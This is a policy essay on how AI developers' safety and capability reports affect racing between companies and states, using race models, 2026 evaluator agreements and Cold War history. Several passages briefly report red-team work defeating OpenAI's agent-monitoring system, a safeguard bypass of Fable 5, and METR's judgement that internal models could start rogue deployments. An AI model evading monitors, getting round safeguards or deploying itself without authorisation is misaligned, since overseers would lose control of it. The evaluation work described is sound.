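Reports at release should matter less, since a competitor can buy access and run its own tests the same day. But it cannot easily test the model without its safeguards, because the public version may refuse dangerous requests, and it cannot see how the developer assesses and controls risk. A competitor therefore learns more from a transparency report about safety practice, which Anthropic's second clause on competitors depends on, than about capability.

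Detailed scores reveal a narrow gap that a report saying only "threshold crossed" would hide, but the 2013 model suggests that the shorter report can also do harm. Suppose there are two teams, the capability ceiling is 1 and enmity is 0.5. If Larkfield has a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.8, Larkfield keeps a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 when nothing is published and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when both scores are published.

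Suppose a regulator announces only that both teams' capabilities are above 0.5. Each team then knows that its rival lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so a team of capability x beats its rival with probability (x − 0.5)/0.5. The rest of the calculation is the same as for private information, except that capability is measured from the threshold instead of from zero. The safety level becomes (x − 0.5)/(1 + e), where e is enmity, which gives 0.27 for Larkfield. That is slightly safer than publishing the scores. It is much more dangerous than publishing nothing, because Larkfield now knows that its rival isn't weak.

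In this example, the single line is safer than detailed scores only when the rival is close behind, with a capability of about 0.77 or more against Larkfield's 0.9. If the rival's capability is 0.55, detailed scores would let Larkfield keep a safety level of 0.7, but the announcement alone still leaves it at 0.27. Averaged over every pair of teams above the line, the disaster risk is 44 percent with nothing published, 67 percent with detailed scores and 78 percent with the announcement alone.

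This calculation keeps the 2013 model's assumption that the leader wins however small its lead, and the differences shrink when a small lead only improves the odds. It also assumes that the announcement gives rivals new information. Leading developers learn nothing from a report that a rival has used more than 10²⁶ operations, so a compute threshold mostly reveals newcomers. A threshold set at a dangerous capability that no one was known to have reached could change behaviour much more, even if the report included no score.

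### Proposals in Congress

No federal law imposes these duties. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the administration's approach in late 2026 as mostly voluntary. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico first reported on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would require developers to test their models, publish reports on new ones and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic set out the underlying ideas in a policy framework in June, with a broader size test than the states use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI is above $500 million or its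 yearly budget for AI research is above $1 billion. The budget test would include a laboratory that spends that much of its investors' money but has no customers.

The draft also contains a trigger that none of the state laws has, a finding by an outside evaluator. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found. The report could come before a release, or even concern a model that the company never meant to sell. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have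 disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

The draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including some of California's. A developer in Larkfield's position might then owe one incident report to the federal government instead of separate reports to three states. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. By that standard, whether states should keep that authority depends on whether the draft bill counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that House members introduced in the summer of 2026.

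A third proposal, released on 26 October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The federal government would see more of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes its relationship with developers. Singer and colleagues identify the same disclosure gap in California, which will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

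Reports on automated research would show how fast a developer is likely to move, and race models give reasons both for and against disclosing this. A company that has agreed to hold back as long as its rivals do needs early signs that one of them is speeding up, and heavy use of AI in research is one such sign. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the belief that a race is decisive to grow when progress looks rapid, and that belief can lead competitors to cut back on safety. If the plan sends the reports only to the government, they would not directly affect rival companies unless an official acts on them or they leak.

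## Who receives the report: the public, regulators or independent evaluators

A developer can report to the public, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Rivals can read any public report, so the choice of audience largely determines what developers learn about each other. It also determines whether anyone who reads the report has the power to stop a dangerous model.

| Audience | What rivals learn | What the public learns | Who can act on it | How it can leak |
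|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Everything in the report | The same | Customers, investors, lawmakers, courts and the rivals themselves | Only the redacted parts can leak |
| A regulator | Only what someone publishes or leaks | A summary, often late | Officials with legal powers | Hacking, records requests, staff who change jobs |
| An independent evaluator | The published findings, minus redactions | The same | Mainly the developer, until the findings are public | Hacking, evaluators who also work with a rival |

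### Publishing to everyone

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because they affect a race differently. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both people alive today and future generations, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives.

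Bostrom argues that publication changes what developers can do as well as what they know about each other. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. A leader may then be unable to pause. If making an otherwise finished AI controllable takes six more months, a team that does the work could lose its lead to a less careful one. Bostrom makes the same point about a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could accept either disadvantage for a while. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

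Bostrom uses a short calculation to illustrate how shared ideas help small groups. Suppose an AI needs k ideas, and each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers then finds a particular idea within y years with probability 1 − exp(−rny). The probability that it finds all k ideas is this value raised to the power k. If a lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding each idea in the time available, a group of ten has a 63 percent chance. If the AI needs three ideas and nobody shares any, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is less than seven times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

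In the race model, publishing methods can reduce safety even when publishing scores increases it. Suppose enmity is 0.5, Larkfield has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, Larkfield chooses a safety level of 0.6. If both publish their scores, Larkfield learns that it is well ahead and raises its safety level to 0.8. If Larkfield also publishes its methods and the rival uses them to close half the gap, Larkfield lowers its safety level to 0.4.

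When Bostrom wrote, the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Companies now keep more of it secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing power and training as examples of subjects on which information is too commercially sensitive to publish. Yet the best models of late 2026 scored within a few points of each other, so secrecy has not kept the leaders far apart. Publishing methods might now do more to help developers further back catch up.

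Public reports also have benefits that confidential ones lack. Outsiders can check them, as METR did with OpenAI's pretraining figures. The reports can also correct a leader's false belief that a rival is close, as in the Larkfield example, and help the public hold developers to account. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

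Later writers have often stressed the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom accepts that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, but warns that it also makes global coordination less likely. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, writes that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create general AI and choose its values. CSET quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks proprietary systems that control what people read and watch are a greater danger than the misuse of open ones. These arguments are about who has the technology, but a law can require developers to report test results without releasing their models. Someone who agrees with LeCun could therefore still want capability scores kept confidential.

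### Reports that only a regulator sees

California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts trade secrets from its published documents to keep the full version for five years. It also exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services from the state's public-records law, so a competitor can't get them by filing a request. The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. After considering the risk to trade secrets, the office and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though each transfer adds people who could leak them.

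The EU's AI Office sees more, including the forecasts in developers' unredacted frameworks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Members of the public can ask the Commission for its documents, but it can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

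Officials still remember what they learned, whichever of these rules applies. EU staff must keep confidential information secret after they leave, and for two years they must tell their old institution about any new job. But a former official who joins a developer can bring useful information without taking a document. In the 2013 race model, knowing that a rival is close behind is enough to affect a developer's choices. The field is small enough for this to be a practical concern. The author notes to the Carnegie study of California's law by Ziosi and others show that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves was from a regulator to a developer, but all three people came from the same small pool of specialists.

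Regulators can often act on what they learn, though their powers vary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can impose fines. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but nobody can block a release under that law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw models, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access to models.

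A regulator who learns that two developers have equally capable models could use that knowledge without telling either of them, for example by requiring the same precautions from both. But if the regulator suddenly gave Larkfield stricter orders than its competitors, those competitors could infer that Larkfield's model was unusually capable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's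 reports. The accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common auditor or choose a testing method. Because the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, a company could comply without the public or a regulator learning what the auditor found.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared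 to have softened.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access Anthropic settled on. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed separate agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects their terms.

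| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own assessments, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a Risk Report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
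| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's usual redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | Its findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its general findings, though its main readers are OpenAI researchers |

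METR can publish even when it disagrees with a redaction at Anthropic, and it may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified as long as it does not reveal the missing information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for the state and can't be sent away by the bank, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

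Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. It must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

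The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models but does not regulate them. It and its American counterpart, CAISI, get early access to models under voluntary agreements. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had examined before its release. They compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same tasks, and rivals can use this kind of comparison to see how their models compare. Security findings can go to the developer before the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI made this public in September 2025, after working with CAISI in July.

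### How evaluators can leak

Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would reduce leaks but make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it used separate staff at each, it would need another way to combine what they learned.

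Hackers also target evaluators. METR restricts its systems to approved devices and lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorized to use, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

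Information can also leak from the evaluator to the developer. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions in advance could train its model on them, and the results would mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that arrangements must protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. An evaluator that publishes its full tests so everyone can check its work may be unable to reuse them.

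### Delayed, averaged and summarised reports

A rule can give one audience the full report and another a later or shorter version. The 2013 race model shows how such rules could affect a leader's precautions. In the examples below, enmity is 0.5, the capability ceiling is 1 and Larkfield's capability is 0.9. Its only rival has a capability of 0.8 in the close race and 0.3 in the wide-gap race.

| Design | What the two developers learn | Larkfield's safety level, close race | Larkfield's safety level, wide gap |
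|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both scores at once | Exactly how far apart they are | 0.2 | 1 |
| Publish the scores too late to affect the race | Nothing in time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Publish the average of the two scores | Exactly how far apart they are | 0.2 | 1 |
| Give a regulator the scores and the public a summary without them | Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving the full report to a regulator and delaying publication both prevent the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 in the close race, but they also forgo the gain from 0.6 to 1 when the gap is wide. The regulator at least knows which case applies and can act, while a fixed delay treats both cases alike. The contents of the summary also matter, because announcing that both developers have passed a capability threshold can be riskier than publishing nothing, as the earlier threshold example showed.

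Publishing only an average can still reveal information about individual developers' scores. Larkfield knows its own score, so if the average of two is 0.85, it can work out that its rival has 0.8. If three developers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and a regulator publishes the average of 0.7, Larkfield can work out that the other two scores add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more. An average over dozens of companies would reveal little about any one of them, but there are only a few leading developers. California's yearly report on incidents has a similar problem, because readers may be able to guess which company was involved.

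For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each of four companies a private report and published a joint one, which presented industry-wide findings about the risk from AI agents instead of averaged test scores. Pooling the results avoided ranking the companies but made it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Delayed reporting can do almost no harm to competition when everyone can already test the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by then, so the results revealed little about its latest capabilities. Independent checks of safety claims can also come late even when no rule requires a delay. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, more than seven and nine weeks after the end of August.

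If a reporting delay hides a company's position from its rivals, it also hides whether the company has broken an agreement to slow down, which is the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. A rule could avoid this conflict by having an evaluator inside each company promptly report whether the company is keeping to the agreed pace, while the company's test scores go only to a regulator or appear months later.

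*Coordinated Pausing* describes a related scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. The auditor would only have to announce that everyone must stop, without saying which model failed or what it could do. But if there were only two developers, the developer that passed would know that its rival had failed. If the test was for dangerous capabilities, that developer would also learn that its rival's model had them.

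Published findings about safety practice usually reveal less about who is ahead than capability results do. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier that year. A competitor could use such findings to check its own monitoring, and they help show whether a rival is as careful as it claims. They could also help an attacker, which is a good reason to let the company fix the flaws before publication.

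### Whom the secrecy protects

Critics object that confidentiality protects companies more than it protects the public, and the 2026 negotiations give them some grounds. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

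Money and access can also influence evaluators without a formal veto. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to evaluate Anthropic, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Nonprofits can feel pressure too. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They stand by their findings, but acknowledged that in drafting, editing and redacting their report they weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

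Employees may also become less willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, the dispute gives other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

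Some redactions are harmless. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the group removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. But outsiders had to take METR's word for it, so the right to criticise a redaction matters most when the evaluator doesn't depend on the company.

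The race models justify less secrecy than the companies want. They support withholding capability scores when developers are closely matched, and Bostrom's argument supports withholding methods. Neither supports hiding whether a company follows its own safety rules, or hiding an incident that reveals little about capability. The 2013 model even supports disclosing that a developer has a wide lead, so a company that wants secrecy in every case must have another reason. That reason may be legitimate, since competitors could copy its work and criminals could misuse it, but a regulator should weigh it separately from the danger of racing.

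The hardest question is who should receive results about models that a company uses only internally. Publishing them could show a close rival exactly how its own progress compares, and this is when the 2013 model favours secrecy. But METR judged in early 2026 that these models could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside the companies, and without publication the public has no way to find out about them. Under the terms of its first assessment, Transluce can study such models at OpenAI but can't publish the results. A regulator could receive the results in full without showing them to rivals, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is voluntary and no law requires OpenAI to share them.

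## Whether reports to a home government speed up racing between states

A regulator that keeps developers' scores confidential does not change a race between companies, because it isn't competing with them. But a national government may be competing with another one. If the United States and China each want the most capable AI first, an American company's report to an American agency gives information to one of the competitors, even if no other company reads it.

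In race models, a report to a home government moves a state from no information towards private information, because the government learns about its own side but not its rival. That change never makes a race safer in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. But even without reports, a government can buy access to released models and read public rankings, so the reports mainly add information about what companies have not yet released.

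### From a report to a rival's response

The argument that reports speed up a race between states depends on every step in a sequence. A government learns from the reports whether its companies lead or trail, and it decides that their position is a matter of national security. It then funds them, shields their work from foreigners or takes it over. A rival state notices, infers that a serious programme is under way and responds with its own.

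A government can tell whether its companies are ahead or behind only if it also knows about foreign models. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found DeepSeek's behind. CAISI needed no confidential reports for this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Unreleased models are harder to compare. If Washington learns in detail what American companies have in development but must guess what Chinese companies have, its estimate of the gap is still partly a guess.

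American officials already treat AI as a security matter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it "a national security issue" in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The race models represent this attitude as enmity. If officials with an enmity of 0.9, instead of 0.5, took over Larkfield's decisions in the earlier example, its safety level without publication would fall from 0.6 to 0.47, even if no one's technology changed. Companies may feel as much enmity as governments do, in which case the takeover would change little.

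Support for national programmes is also easy to find. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). So far the United States has mostly funded and shielded AI development rather than taken it over.

China would not read the reports, so its response would depend on what it could see, such as new budgets, export controls and companies that suddenly stopped publishing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American crash programme could start a race. If China is already going as fast as it can, American reports can hardly speed it up.

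A report to a home government affects racing only if some possible finding would change the government's decision. A government that learns it trails may speed up to catch up, and one that learns it leads may speed up to protect its lead. If officials would speed up on either finding, they would probably have done so without a report, in which case the report is not the cause.

### What an informed government can do instead

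A government has to know about a model before it can restrain it. Reports could let officials demand better safeguards, delay a release or require the same precautions from every domestic company, so that none falls behind its rivals at home by being careful.

Accurate reports from American companies could also calm officials who think those companies are further behind than they are. But the reports won't correct exaggerated estimates of Chinese progress, and could even increase officials' fears by showing that AI progress is fast in general.

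The third benefit of domestic reporting is that it makes agreements between states possible. A state cannot credibly promise that its developers will stay below a limit on training runs if it does not know what they are training, so reporting has to come before most agreements between governments. Reporting does not, however, make governments want an agreement.

### What American companies have told Washington

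In October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering industry towards national defence, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were protected and how the models did in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using these powers.

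In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly and to cover activities planned for the next six months. Its stated reasons fit the chain above fairly closely. The government wanted to know how many firms were building such models, so that it could judge whether it needed to stimulate their development, and whether the models were safe and secure. The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office (Mondaq, 2026). No decision to speed up or slow down is publicly known to have been based on the reports companies had already sent.

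The repeal did not slow the race. A new order that same week made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. No general duty to report training runs existed in the ten months between the two orders, so racing clearly does not need mandatory reports, although reports could still add to it.

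Companies kept sharing models voluntarily, and the arrangement grew after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well a model could break into computer systems. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from across government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", so the first step in the chain is one of their stated purposes.

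Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from putting speed first "in a bid to beat China". Officials who learned more about a model grew more cautious, which is the opposite of what the chain predicts. They also became more possessive. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that around the same time the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government.

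Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Agencies test the models' cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The section containing these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

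The order also shifted oversight towards the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury, which now have central roles (Austin and Barsky 2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" after consulting other officials, including some from the Department of War, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The NSA is part of that department and breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in the same month the administration restricted CAISI, the civilian tester that had published some of its findings.

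The administration finished the detailed framework on 3 August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, secret thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Foreign governments can't see the terms either, so an official in Beijing has no published terms to check for whether the NSA uses its 30 days only for testing or also to build up its own hacking.

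### The suspension of June 2026

The clearest case of the government acting on what it knew about a model came ten days after the June order. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

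The letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. The government had helped test those safeguards before launch, so it knew the model well. But by Anthropic's account, news of a bypass prompted the directive, not a result from that testing.

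The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. An informed government showed restraint by holding back a powerful model for 18 days until its maker improved the safeguards. But the directive limited who could use the models and did nothing to slow their development. It also exempted Americans, which treats a model as a strategic asset to keep from foreigners. An official worried only about misuse would have had little reason to make that exemption.

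A company's other dealings with the government complicate reporting further. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A company in that position gives its test results to a government that is also its customer, regulator and opponent in court.

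### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, named with the president's preferred term for AI. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

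The force has no reporting powers of its own so far, but it could decide where future reports go. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has also rejected a pause and promised to promote AI and safety together, as the government did with aviation. He took these positions before the force had gathered any evidence, so developers' later reports did not cause them.

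### What Chinese companies must file

China has required reports from AI companies for longer than the United States has, though mostly on different subjects. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch, describing the service and the type of algorithm and attaching a self-assessment. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have also needed a security assessment, and in practice they register the model before launch. The national regulator had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024.

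The assessment deals mainly with content. A technical standard from February 2024 told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, covering risks that range from subversion to discrimination. A model had to give acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time. The regulator therefore learns much more about what a chatbot will say than about whether the underlying model could hack a power station.

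The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. They don't cover models used only inside the company, so they provide little information about the hidden progress that matters most in a race. Foreigners can learn from the public registry which products exist, but not how strong they are. Beijing surely has other ways to learn what its leading companies are doing, including party committees, state investors and direct requests, but outsiders can't see those.

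Under Chinese rules from September 2021, companies must report flaws in their own software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares those reports with bodies linked to the state security service, which runs hacking operations. A report meant to get software fixed could therefore help an attacker before the fix arrives. An American official who knows this will assume that Chinese AI reports can also reach the security service, and a Chinese official can draw the same conclusion about American reports from the NSA's new role.

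### What past races show about secrecy and estimates

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, though the record only partly supports their readings. They use the missile gap to show that secrecy is dangerous when a state believes itself far behind, and the race to launch a satellite to show that openness is dangerous when rivals are close. Their example of safe secrecy is South Africa's nuclear bombs, and their example of safe openness is the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

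In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States built quickly. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 such missiles in 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

In September 1961, American intelligence estimated, largely from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. It never found exactly four missiles at the time. That number matches the pads at Plesetsk, the main operational base, as later accounts describe it. The American force passed 1,000 missiles in 1967, not 1965. The United States had given its first long-range missile, the Atlas, top priority in 1955, before the Soviet boasts.

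Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible, and American secrecy prolonged it in public after President Eisenhower had good reason to reject it. Flights by U-2 spy planes had led him to doubt the alarming figures, but he could not say why without revealing the flights. The higher numbers therefore circulated through leaks and helped John F. Kennedy's campaign in 1960. The Air Force, which produced the highest estimates, also stood to gain the most missiles from them.

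Most of the build-up came after officials knew the missile gap was imaginary, so the false estimate alone can't explain it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), puts more weight on bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress. These explanations are compatible because uncertainty about Soviet plans gave the Air Force something to bargain with.

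Accurate disclosure did not calm the Soviet Union either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The 2013 race model predicts that a laggard that learns it is far behind will stop taking risks. Khrushchev instead sent missiles to Cuba the following year, and many historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among his reasons.

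The satellite race fits the model better, though Sputnik surprised Eisenhower's government less than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. Intelligence officers had told the government that a Soviet satellite was possible in 1957, and days after the October launch one official told the president that Moscow had done America a good turn by establishing the right to fly over other countries in space. It was the press, the public and Congress that panicked. The first American satellite followed in January 1958 on an Army rocket, after the Navy's Vanguard exploded on the pad. So a public demonstration pushed a fairly well-informed government into a race it had not wanted to run.

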